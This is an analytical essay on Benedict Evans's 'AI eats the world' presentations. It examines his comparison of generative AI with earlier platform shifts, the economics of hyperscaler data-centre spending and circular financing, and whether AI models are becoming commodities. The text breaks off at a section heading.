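# Benedict Evans's "AI eats the world" presentations and their account of generative AI

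## The presentations and the comparison with earlier platform shifts

Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, published four slide presentations titled "AI eats the world" between November 2024 and May 2026. They are about generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Each edition has roughly 60 to 90 slides, mostly charts and short headings. Evans compares generative AI with the personal computer, the web and the smartphone, and he bases much of what he expects of AI on that comparison, including who will profit, how fast it will spread and how much it will change.

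Evans began his career in investment banking, where he covered telecoms companies, and then worked as an independent mobile industry analyst, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026). He joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2014 as a partner and analyst, left in 2020, and has been independent since. He often uses phone networks as a precedent for developments in AI, which reflects his years covering telecoms.

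Evans's *Presentations* page lists fifteen of these slide decks, going back to 2013. The first three are titled "Mobile is Eating the World". The phrase echoes "Why Software Is Eating the World", an August 2011 essay by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the firm Evans later joined. Dubach's *Is AI Really Eating the World?* describes the essay as an account of software transforming industries and disrupting established businesses. Evans's claims are less sweeping than his titles. In May 2026, above charts comparing New York taxis with Uber and American hotels with Airbnb, he wrote that software sometimes eats the world "and sometimes it only nibbles".

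The leading question has changed from edition to edition. In November 2024, Evans asked how far the technology would scale, how it was useful, and how companies would deploy it (*AI eats the world*, 2024). Scaling came first because nobody knew how long large language models (LLMs) would keep improving. These programs, which run products such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text to continue or answer text, and they had improved mainly because developers kept adding data and computing power. The May 2025 edition of *AI eats the world* (2025) split the subject into building models and deploying them. The November 2025 edition of *AI eats the world* (2025) has one half on the technology industry ("inside tech") and another on everyone else ("outside tech"). By May 2026, the headings were capital, deployment and change (*AI eats the world*, 2026). Evans gave a fifth presentation, "AI Questions",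 at the Slush conference in Helsinki in November 2026.

Over those first eighteen months, the presentations went from opening with a section on how good the models will become to having no section on it. The comparison with earlier technologies, however, depends on how good they become.

### The argument from earlier platforms

A platform shift, as Evans uses the term, is a change in the technology on which people build new products and companies. He counts one every 10 to 15 years: mainframes, PCs, the web, smartphones and now generative AI. When a new platform arrives, the technology industry's innovation, investment and company creation move to it. New gatekeepers appear and markets grow. Companies outside the industry have to work out whether the platform is a new tool, a new source of revenue or a threat to their existence.

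The intervals between platform shifts roughly fit this pattern. IBM's PC went on sale in 1981, the web reached the general public around 1995, the iPhone came out in 2007 and ChatGPT in late 2022, which gives gaps of 14, 12 and 15 years. Money and effort have also visibly shifted to AI. In May 2025 Evans charted the companies going through Y Combinator, a large American start-up programme, and wrote in the heading that almost every new one was an AI company. A year later the four biggest data-centre builders planned to spend a total of about $700 billion in 2026.

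Evans's sequence contains only three completed transitions, and he chose them knowing how they had turned out. It omits technologies that drew platform-sized investment but never became platforms. The most obvious omission is virtual and augmented reality, in which Evans himself put Meta's investment at $60 billion or more by late 2024. The sequence is therefore decent evidence about what happens once a platform has taken hold, but much weaker evidence about how large the next one will be.

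According to Evans, early leaders often lose, and he uses two charts to show this. One traces the share of all computers sold worldwide that ran Microsoft's operating systems. Microsoft dominated while "computer" meant a PC, but smartphones then made it, in Evans's word, irrelevant. Its failure to carry its lead to the next platform is a warning to Google or Meta. The other chart, from the November 2025 edition, covers PC sales from 1975 to 2000 and shows Apple, one of the early sellers, giving way to IBM-compatible machines, which arrived later. That example is a warning to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

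Microsoft lost its hold over what software developers built for, but "lost" is too strong if it suggests that the business failed. Its share of the units in the chart fell largely because people bought phones in enormous numbers. Microsoft remained rich enough to be one of the four companies now spending the most on AI. Apple came back to lead in smartphones.

An incumbent can therefore miss a platform and still prosper, and some critics think the incumbents will not miss this one. In *Market Reorganization, Not 'Platform Shift'*, Shekhawat accepts Evans's description of the scale of the change but objects to the label. Shekhawat argues that "platform shift" has become a catch-all, and that the current wave of technology is strengthening existing platforms as their owners build AI into them. Evans had partly answered this in May 2025, when he noted that incumbents always try to absorb the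 new thing into their existing strategies, an attempt that may not succeed. The size of the newcomers also counts against Shekhawat's argument. In May 2026 Evans compared the private market values of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic with the combined value, at flotation, of every venture-backed company that went public in the United States from 1995 to 2000. Investors' valuing two young companies on that scale would be hard to explain if existing platforms were absorbing the whole wave.

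The last lesson from earlier platform shifts is that nobody could pick the winning products in advance. For the early internet, Evans lists AOL, Yahoo, portals, and PointCast, which sent news to idle computer screens. For the mobile internet, he lists WAP, a cut-down web for early phones, along with Nokia and RIM, the maker of the BlackBerry. All of these once looked like at least a large part of the future. Sceptics who asked what anyone would do with 3G, the first fast mobile data networks, did no better. As Evans put it in May 2025, the answer turned out to be smartphones that replaced PCs at five to ten times the scale.

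Evans keeps a matching list for generative AI, with a question mark after every entry. In November 2025 it included web browsers, voice, wearable devices and "agentic" products, meaning software in which a model carries out a multi-step task by itself. Six months later he had removed "agentic" and added "app stores". He gave no reason, but by then agents no longer seemed comparable to WAP.

### How big, and why only that big

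If generative AI is the next case in the series, the change will be large and its winners will be hard to predict. Evans usually also sets an upper limit on AI's importance. *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, the Lenny's Newsletter page for a podcast interview published at the end of May 2026, describes his most controversial opinion as the view that AI will matter as much as the internet or the smartphone did, and no more. According to the page, he also places AI in its "1997", a stage that is early, exciting and deeply uncertain.

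In Farnam Street's interview transcript *Benedict Evans*, Evans calls AI the biggest thing since the iPhone, and "only the biggest thing since the iPhone". He describes himself as a centrist between people who see less in it and people who compare it with electricity or the industrial revolution. His base case is that people will build everything new around AI for 10 or 15 years, and then something else will come along. He says that in ten years "it'll just be software", and he expects its effect on employment to be roughly like that of the earlier platform shifts.

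The lower limit is well supported and does not depend on further progress. According to the summary in Podcast Digest's *The most rational take on AI you'll hear this year* (2026), Evans said in the Lenny's interview that the technology would change the world over the next decade even if the models stopped improving tomorrow.

An upper limit on the size of the shift barely appears on the slides. The closest is a conditional in the November 2025 edition, where Evans remarked that if the change were only as big as mobile or the internet, that would be plenty. This is a sensible reason for a business audience not to worry about the upper limit, but it doesn't show that one exists. The history doesn't show it either. Evans himself describes each shift as bringing bigger markets than the last, and smartphones outsold PCs several times over, so someone extending that series would guess that generative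 AI will be bigger than mobile. And if people in 1997 could not foresee what the internet was for, they could hardly have known how large it would get. It seems odd to be so sure about the size of generative AI when its products are so uncertain.

The limit therefore has to come from the claim that generative AI is the same kind of thing as its predecessors, and Evans himself has expressed doubts about that. In November 2024 he described two possible outcomes of scaling. If adding data and computing power stopped improving LLMs, they would be "just" more software, and thousands of companies would build products with them. If it kept improving them, they might do "everything", and the world might need much less software. He cited Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, who would not blindly extrapolate the trend by another three orders of magnitude, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology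 officer, who advised keeping open the possibility that six years of improvement would continue. Evans also listed practical obstacles, including waits for chips and electric power and the supply of training data, and asked whether progress was already slowing.

The fork still appears in the May 2025 edition, as a choice between "Everything" and "just the New Thing". Both branches concern products and the industry's structure. All four editions treat AI as a question of business and technology, and none has a section on catastrophic risk.

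In November 2025, Evans made the most important concession in the series. He wrote that people knew the physical limits of what PCs, the web and smartphones could do within the next year, but that they do not know how much better LLMs could get. The distinction is real. In 2008, any engineer could say that next year's phone would not run for a month on one charge or download a film in a second, even though nobody knew which apps would succeed. Evans illustrated the uncertainty about LLMs with Brin, who thought the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work) was on, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thought AGI needed several more breakthroughs. On the next slide, he drew the familiar row of platforms with a large question mark at the end.

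The May 2026 edition omits the question mark. Evans instead told anyone who thinks generative AI breaks the pattern that it is "totally different", just like the last time. He addressed this reply to 25-year-olds, who are too young to remember how exciting and unprecedented the earlier shifts seemed. He added that the market, the capital markets and the opportunity are all different now, as they always are.

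This is a fair warning against being dazzled, since every new platform feels novel and the feeling is little help in understanding this one. But Evans had named a particular difference six months earlier, and a general remark about differences does not answer it. Unknown limits probably don't affect the claim that early leaders may lose, but they plainly affect the claim that AI will be only as big as mobile.

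### What happened to "Not yet"

A slide from November 2024 is the most difficult evidence for Evans to explain. Under a heading about how LLMs are useful, he listed synthesis and summary, and then "Reasoning? (Not yet)". On another slide he suggested that a model asked a question in effect works out what answers to such questions tend to look like, or what the average person would probably say. His judgement about reasoning was open to dispute even then, because OpenAI was already selling o1-preview, its first model sold specifically as a reasoning model, which appears in his price chart in the same edition.

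Eighteen months later an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder (May 2026) reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science (September 2026) reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The proof has passed a computer check, but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's credit for the method.

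Evans's "not yet" left room for change, but the November 2025 concession was about how fast that change came. Three editions after he judged that models did not reason, they were settling problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The smartphone underwent no comparable change between 2007 and 2009, when it improved in ways that people in the industry could foresee.

In May 2026 Evans proposed that AI can automate anything with enough training data, and anything where "verification is scalable", meaning that someone can check many results with little effort. That would account for AI's results in mathematics, where a computer can check proofs line by line. Most office work can't be checked this way, so a model that settles a famous conjecture may still be poor at choosing a supplier.

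AI research falls somewhere in between, and this is where the comparison with earlier platforms is weakest. Researchers can measure whether a change to how a model learns raises its scores, but it is harder to check which changes are worth trying. If models nevertheless come to do most of this research, each better model will shorten the wait for the next. Engineers used PCs to design better PCs, but people still did the inventing, at roughly human speed. Without that limit, there is no reason to expect 10 or 15 years of building on a settled technology.

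Informed people disagree about when this might happen. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", published that November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious, giving about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

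These are forecasts, and a well-informed podcaster's change of mind is still only an opinion. But even Erdil's date of 2040, the slow scenario here, is fourteen years away, which is within the 10 to 15 years that Evans allows for building on generative AI before something else comes along. Evans's upper limit therefore conflicts with both the cautious forecast and the bold one. To keep it, he has to think that both forecasts are badly wrong, or that the economy will absorb even very capable AI slowly.

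The second of these is his better defence, and it resembles his argument in *AI, tools and transformation* (September 2026). There Evans disputes the idea that AI will replace most existing software because anyone can now ask a model to build a tool or simply do the task. He thinks that most people are not tool-builders and do not instinctively think about how their job could be done differently, and that companies change slowly for reasons that have little to do with how good the software is. This is persuasive as an account of a typical large company, but less so for the labs that train the most capable models. They are full of tool-builders who don't need persuading to use their own product, so if the loop from better models to faster research starts anywhere, it will start there.

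### The slide with two answers

Evans has summed up his approach in a single slide, which he has revised over time. In November 2024 its heading was "Perhaps, all AI questions have one of two answers". The answers were that it will work like every other platform shift, and that no one knows. In May 2025 he changed "Perhaps" to "Posit" and kept both answers. By May 2026 he had dropped the qualifier, and the question "What happened the last time that everything changed?" had replaced one of the answers.

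The heading became more assertive, though the claim behind it became weaker. "It will work like every other platform shift" is a prediction that could be false, while asking what happened last time is a method that a person can follow and still decide that this time is different. Evans also changed the line that goes with the slide. He used to say that no one really knows whether this will be like everything else, and he now says that history doesn't repeat but generally rhymes.

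No outcome could count against the slide, because its two answers together cover every possibility. If AI follows the old pattern, the first answer was right, and if it does something startling, the second was right that no one knew. Evans's remark about AGI also fits any outcome. TeamDay's *Benedict Evans*, a summary of a podcast he recorded with Andreessen Horowitz, quotes him as saying that AGI is either already here and just small software, or five years away and always will be.

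The slide is partly a joke, so it would be a little harsh to hold this against it. When a reader described the May 2026 edition as 80 slides of saying "we don't know", Evans called that slightly facetious but also kind of true, according to Podcast Digest. Executives who want to know which AI product will win in 2030 can learn from the slide that the answer isn't known yet, and that it would be useful to read about 1997.

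In the same edition, Evans told his audience to "presume radical uncertainty". Someone who follows that advice cannot also be confident that AI will be only as big as the internet, because radical uncertainty includes the possibility that it will be bigger.

Evans's more specific claims are easier to test. If AI affects employment far more than the PC or the web did, or if machines take over most AI research before the end of the 2030s, his comparison with earlier platform shifts will have failed, despite his caveat that "no one knows". Other claims can be tested sooner because they concern what companies are already spending and the prices customers already pay.

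## Whether the spending on data centres can pay off

The companies building data centres for AI have repeatedly raised their spending plans. In November 2024 Evans put the capital expenditure (capex, money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and chips) of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at about $220 billion for the year, $90 billion more than in 2023. In November 2025 Evans gave two totals for 2025 on consecutive slides, about $400 billion and about $350 billion, without reconciling them. Actual capex that year was close to $400 billion. The second slide also showed that the companies had almost doubled their planned growth for 2025 during the year. By May 2026 Evans put the four companies' planned spending for 2026 at about $700 billion.

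The latest capital spending forecasts from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are a little higher. Fitzgerald (2026, *Follow the CAPEX*) adds up the guidance that came with their third-quarter results and gets $720 billion to $740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. The four spent more than $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027.

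The totals on the slides include capital leases, which are long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. They also include Amazon's spending outside its cloud business, AWS. Amazon doesn't directly report how much of its capex goes to AWS, though it describes the share as the vast majority. By Fitzgerald's figures, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, so about a third went elsewhere. If that held all year, the four companies' total would include some $75 billion that has little to do with AI, a large sum but not enough to change the overall conclusion.

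For scale, Evans notes that telecoms companies worldwide invest about $300 billion a year, and oil and gas companies about $1 trillion. Six months earlier, his oil figure was about $540 billion because he counted only "upstream" work, which is finding and extracting oil and gas. On that narrower measure, four technology companies already invest more than the oil industry. The comparison is good evidence that the world can finance construction on this scale, but it is little help in judging whether the investment will pay off.

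### The case for building too much

In November 2024, Evans described the spending, with a question mark, as an "asymmetric bet", in which spending too much may hurt less than losing the next platform. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, had already told investors that "the risk of under-investing is significantly greater than the risk of over-investing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that the worst case was having "just pre-built for a couple of years".

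Suppose, for example, that a company would waste $200 billion by overbuilding and lose $2 trillion of its value by missing the platform. If *p* is the probability that it will need the capacity, it should build when *p* × 2,000 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 200, or when *p* is above about 9%. A board could therefore approve the data centres even if it were very sceptical about AI.

The risk of missing the platform is a reason to build something, but companies are deciding how much to spend, not whether to spend at all. Alphabet might be choosing between $180 billion and $200 billion, and the last $20 billion probably reduces that risk much less than the first. The same argument supported $220 billion of spending by the four companies in 2024 and would support a trillion in 2027, so they can't use it to decide when to stop.

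Zuckerberg's version also assumes that early capacity keeps its value until customers arrive. Buildings and power connections mostly keep their value, but chips lose it faster. Alphabet told investors, in remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, that about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and the rest on data centres, which last from seven to 40. If a new data centre sat idle for two years, its servers would lose a third of their useful life, or about $22 of every $100 spent on the project. If the chips were useful for only three years, the loss would be about $43.

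Three years is a pessimistic assumption, but not an unreasonable one. According to *AI Capex Arms Race*, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, now releases a new design every year instead of every two. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that once the successor to its Hopper chips shipped, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". The essay also cites the investor Michael Burry's estimate that the largest data-centre companies will understate depreciation, the yearly charge for ageing equipment, by a total of about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

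For now, a shortage protects the owners of older chips. Microsoft's Kevin Scott has said it has been "almost impossible" to build capacity fast enough since ChatGPT launched, and customers who can't get new chips will pay to use old ones. But the asymmetric bet concerns what happens if companies build too much. In a glut, customers could choose newer chips, and the older ones would lose value fastest just when their owners had too many.

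Companies can also build too much between them even when each one's bet is sensible. If four companies each expect to win 40% of a market and build for it, they will together build 160% of what the market needs. Unless the market turns out much bigger than they expected, some of them will win less business than they built for. Evans came close to this point in November 2025 with a slide headed "Rational actors?", where he asked what you would do if your company was sitting on a bubble. Nvidia could use its spare cash to buy demand for its chips. OpenAI could swap its expensive shares for hard assets. Oracle, an older software company losing business to the cloud, could borrow heavily to get into the new market. Each move makes sense for the company making it, but they all add to the construction.

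### Cash, leases and circular revenue

The big technology companies used to need little capital, which they paid for from their own cash. In May 2026 Evans charted their capital spending as a share of sales since 2010 and wrote "not any more". Six months earlier he still thought the hyperscalers, which run the largest data centres, could afford the spending "up to a point".

Most of them now seem to be near that point. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion also reflected a European fine and chips it is stockpiling to sell. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports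 that Microsoft did much better than investors expected, while infrastructure costs pushed some of its rivals towards the capital markets.

Companies short of cash can get someone else to own their data centres. Evans titled a slide on such deals "Here comes the 'structure'". Meta is putting up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. Other investors supply the remaining $33 billion or so. The arrangement spreads the risk, but Meta will owe the rent whether or not it needs the capacity.

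The pattern Evans calls "circular revenue" is more worrying, because it can make demand look larger than it is. Nvidia makes a large profit selling chips to hyperscalers and invests some of it in OpenAI, which can't pay for its plans from its own sales. OpenAI contracts to rent computing power from Oracle, which borrows money to build a data centre and fill it with Nvidia chips. Some of the money Nvidia invested then comes back to it as revenue.

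Whether this circular financing matters depends on who else wanted the chips. Nvidia announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI that never closed, and replaced it with a $30 billion one in February 2026. Suppose all $30 billion came back to Nvidia as chip sales. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so those chips would cost about $7.6 billion to make, and Nvidia would in effect be swapping them for $30 billion of OpenAI shares. If nobody else would have bought the chips, the sale is almost no evidence of demand. The circularity hardly matters if other customers were waiting for them, because Nvidia then gave up $30 billion of ordinary sales.

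In late 2026 other customers were probably waiting. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year alone, so a $30 billion investment spread over several quarters can account for only a small part of its sales. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of those products, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, came from AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses. Fragile, debt-funded demand is more likely to come from this second group, though it also includes many ordinary companies.

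Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November 2026, after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting. Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*, linked that week's market fall to doubts about whether the AI buildout would pay off. But Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, relates that Reuters could not determine which accounting issues the regulator was examining. Huang's recent resignation also gave investors another reason to sell. The fall is therefore not evidence that circular deals inflated Nvidia's revenue.

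### OpenAI's building plans

OpenAI has the most ambitious plans and no older business to pay for them. In November 2025 Evans listed its commitments to more than 30 gigawatts of capacity for $1.4 trillion. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI also hoped eventually to build a gigawatt of capacity every week, at $20 billion each. That would cost $1.04 trillion a year, more than the big four together plan to spend in 2026. Evans pointed out that it would also add capacity equivalent to two-thirds of the world's existing data centres every year.

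The two sets of figures don't fit together well. Thirty gigawatts for $1.4 trillion is about $47 billion per gigawatt, and at that price building a gigawatt a week would cost $2.4 trillion a year. Unless the figures cover different things, OpenAI was hoping both to find a trillion dollars a year and to cut the cost of building by more than half.

By May 2026 Evans had added a smaller figure beside the $1.4 trillion, $600 billion by 2030, also with a question mark. Over five years that is $120 billion a year, less than Meta alone expects to spend in 2026 and about a ninth of the gigawatt-a-week plan. The $1.4 trillion never had a timetable, so OpenAI could still spend it later. Evans had warned in 2025 that some of the industry's "bragawatts" might be more performative than real, and the $1.4 trillion looks like an example.

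### Price, use and capacity

A slide on spending in the May 2026 edition says that "price, use and capex are out of equilibrium". Evans means that several forces are affecting the need for data centres at once, and nobody knows where they will balance. Demand is growing very fast and far exceeds supply. But by his figures, inference (running a trained model to answer requests) becomes 50 to 100 times more efficient each year, which reduces the need. The need could also rise or fall depending on the mix of models people use, how long equipment lasts, and how much labs spend on a new leading model every six to nine months.

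Rapid gains in efficiency are a risk for data centre owners, because capacity could sit idle if use doesn't grow as fast. Labs measure use in tokens, which are small units of text. The capacity they need is the number of tokens people use divided by the number each unit of capacity can produce. If efficiency rises 50-fold in a year, people must use 50 times as many tokens to keep the same data centres busy, other things being equal. If companies also double their capacity that year, use must rise 100-fold. If efficiency rises 50-fold each year for two years, use must rise 2,500-fold, even without new data centres.

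Growth like that would be very hard to sustain, yet the data centres are full. The figure, for which Evans gives no source, probably measures something narrower than the slide suggests. Its lower end matches a finding by the research group Epoch AI, cited in *AI Capex Arms Race*, that inference costs fell by a median factor of 50 a year. Epoch AI was tracking the price of reaching a fixed level of performance. Last year's ability does become very cheap, but many customers use up much of the gain by moving to a newer model or giving an agent a longer task.

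A 50-fold yearly fall in price works out at about 62% a quarter, which can be roughly checked against Anthropic's accounts. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts on new model versions and contract discounts left Anthropic's revenue about $600 million, or around 3%, lower than it would otherwise have been. Customers were plainly not getting the same service for 62% less. They might if they decided that an older model was good enough, and data centres could then empty quickly. Whether labs can keep charging for the newest model therefore matters to data-centre owners as well as to the labs.

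### Whether demand is catching up

In May 2026, Evans used the monthly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to show "unprecedented growth". The two lines on his chart aren't quite comparable, since OpenAI reports net revenue and Anthropic reports gross revenue, which includes money its sales partners keep. Anthropic has since published much better figures in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation.

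Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Most of it came from customers paying for tokens, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic's revenue is therefore a fairly direct measure of paid demand for computing capacity. Its quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%.

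Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, so the operating loss is more informative. Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to computing power bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. It also cited $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. When a company pays extra for capacity at short notice, that is a good sign for whoever built the capacity. It also supports Pichai's point, since having too little capacity can be expensive.

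To avoid paying those prices in future, Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The $895 billion alone equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would reach about $79 billion a quarter within a year and the commitments would look manageable, but at 10% a quarter it would reach only $25 billion.

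The sums for the hyperscalers are similar. If the big four divide $700 billion between servers and buildings as Alphabet does, and the chips last six years and the buildings 20, customers would have to bring in about $88 billion a year, after running costs, to cover the depreciation on that one year of construction. With three-year chips the figure is $164 billion. If the four kept spending $700 billion a year, annual depreciation would pass $500 billion by the sixth year, even with six-year chips. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year, and much of that has to pay for things other than chips and buildings. The rest of the return has to come from OpenAI, other cloud customers, and uses such as better advertising. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong cloud growth at both companies, so some of that return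 is arriving.

Nvidia's results are weaker evidence of a payoff than they look, because its revenue is largely other companies' capital spending. That revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion for the quarter, and Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the next. These figures measure how much companies are willing to spend on AI, and they would look just as strong shortly before a bubble burst.

The technology writer Azeem Azhar nevertheless still thinks there is no bubble. On the day Nvidia's shares fell 14%, *Model Behavior* (Azhar and Swedback, 2026), an interview about his work, pointed readers to a post making that case. The best evidence for his view is the shortage of capacity and Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year. The evidence against it is that the companies' free cash flow has collapsed while they plan to spend even more.

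Evans expects new technologies to produce bubbles. He wrote in November 2025 that people who say "this is different" are generally right, because every bubble is different, "but it can still be a bubble". He didn't give a date or say how much spending would be too much. On the figures for late 2026, the companies have not yet built more capacity than customers will use, but they have committed to so much that a year or two of merely good growth would leave some of them with data centres they can't pay for.

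## Whether AI models are commodities, and who would then capture the value

Someone has to earn enough from AI to pay for the data centres, and Evans doubts that the labs will manage it for long. In May 2026 Evans put his reasons on one slide, under the heading "A provisional thesis". He made four claims:

1. Models are commodities, meaning that buyers can swap one supplier's for another's, and they have no network effects.
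2. Chat is a terrible way to use them, so general use needs applications.
3. The labs can't build all of those applications, or have their models generate them.
4. Models will therefore be just infrastructure, and innovation will move "up the stack", to the companies that build products on top of them.

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, an essay from early 2026, Evans argues that no AI lab has a network effect like the one that protected Windows. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Developers had to write for Windows because it had almost all the users, and people had to buy Windows PCs because they ran almost all the software, so rivals couldn't break in however much they spent. In AI, about half a dozen organisations have models of roughly equal ability, and they overtake one another every few weeks. People who use a product built on one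 of these models don't know or care which one it is. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may discourage a user from leaving, but it doesn't make ChatGPT better for anyone else, so Evans calls it stickiness rather than a network effect.

Evans's doubt that labs can build every application rests on his view of where software comes from. In his September essay, he writes that every template in Excel's menu still became a company, because noticing that a task needs its own tool is harder than making the tool. He describes Carta as a $4 billion company that manages one spreadsheet for the chief financial officer. He compares the labs' ready-made versions for particular professions, "Claude for X", to those templates, and thinks they are helpful but not the answer.

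Evans is probably right about applications in general, but a lab doesn't need all of them. In his own chart of corporate AI spending in March 2026, coding came first, ahead of legal work and customer support, and both OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding tools. They could leave thousands of smaller applications to other companies and still compete for the biggest market.

### How the thesis hardened

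In November 2024, Evans wrote only that models were "converging on a commodity". Buyers could choose between the best model and one 90% as good at 5% of the price, and Meta was giving its models away. He left open whether an LLM would be one component among many or the platform that everything else plugged into.

By May 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company backed by a Chinese hedge fund, had come close to the best American models with capex that Evans put at $500 million. Evans wrote that this "just proves the point", and that models were commodities "for now". In November 2025 he called them "near-commodities" and asked where the value would be instead. His possible answers included the best model, the most capital, proprietary data, distribution and ordinary software companies, and he didn't choose between them until six months later.

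His evidence about the models had hardly changed in those six months. His own chart showed the labs' revenue growing very fast, which if anything counts against the thesis. Evans attributes the growth to a temporary shortage. He argues that labs can charge according to what the work is worth to the customer while demand exceeds supply, but are unlikely to have that power in the long term.

### Scores, products and profits

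Most of Evans's evidence concerns how models score on tests. This evidence implies low profits only if similar scores mean that buyers can swap one model for another, and if interchangeable products have thin margins.

His "90% as good" can understate the difference between models. The ratings come from LMArena, a site where people see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. As with chess ratings, the difference between two ratings is meaningful, but their ratio isn't. If the best model has a rating of 1,350, a model rated 10% lower is 135 points behind. Leaving ties aside, people should prefer the better model's answer in 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−135/400)) of contests, or about 69%. That difference hardly matters for a dinner recipe, but a law firm might pay a lot for the better model.

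By October 2025 the leading labs' scores were closer together than that on LMArena and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Evans warned that such tests are saturated, meaning the best models already score close to the maximum. A saturated test can't rank the models at the top.

Two models that tie on the tests might still differ on harder work. Suppose that on a company's own tasks, one reaches 80% of the standard the company expects of its employees and the other reaches 60%. If the shortfall roughly indicates how much a person has to correct afterwards, the second model leaves twice as much to fix. Buyers could discover this gap only by testing the models on their own work, which isn't how people buy a commodity.

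Buyers do seem able to switch models for less demanding work. In May 2025 Evans charted dozens of models with different trade-offs between cost and performance, so customers who didn't need the best answers had many cheaper options.

Some companies have gone further and moved most of their work to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In an interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, Azeem Azhar gave Shopify, Airbnb and Coinbase as examples, and said they are far more technically capable than a typical large company. He also thinks customers should record what they send to a model so that they can switch suppliers more easily.

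Azhar compares AI models to databases, where free and proprietary products each account for about half of use. Many companies still pay for Oracle's database, more because of the support and assurance than its technical merits. Azhar expects open models to put pressure on the labs' prices but not to end their businesses.

Evans's price charts support a narrower claim than the one he draws from them. One shows that the cost of matching GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o fell steeply until the end of 2024, but it does not show what customers will pay for the newest models.

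Even interchangeable products can be very profitable. Memory chips are close substitutes, but the three companies that dominate the kind AI needs have sold out a year ahead, according to Azhar. Memory has risen from 2% of the cost of a data centre in 2021 to 18%. He points out that memory makers tend to lose their gains when the market turns down. Price competition depends on spare capacity. A lab whose data centres are full can't serve its rival's customers, so it has little reason to cut prices to win them.

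Some price competition has started anyway. Tunguz (2026) reports in *A Change in AI Strategy* that OpenAI cut prices on its Luna model by more than 80% to win share. From August to early October, the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53% to the mid-40s. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, concludes that models have become commodities, with prices down 41% and use up 50%. If those two figures cover the same purchases, customers spent about 11.5% less (0.59 × 1.5 = 0.885). But the average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no lab cuts its prices. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts cost it only about 3% of its revenue between the second and third quarters. The market seems to be splitting into cheap models for routine work and expensive ones for the rest, and Evans's thesis describes the cheap models much better than the expensive ones.

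### The comparison with mobile networks

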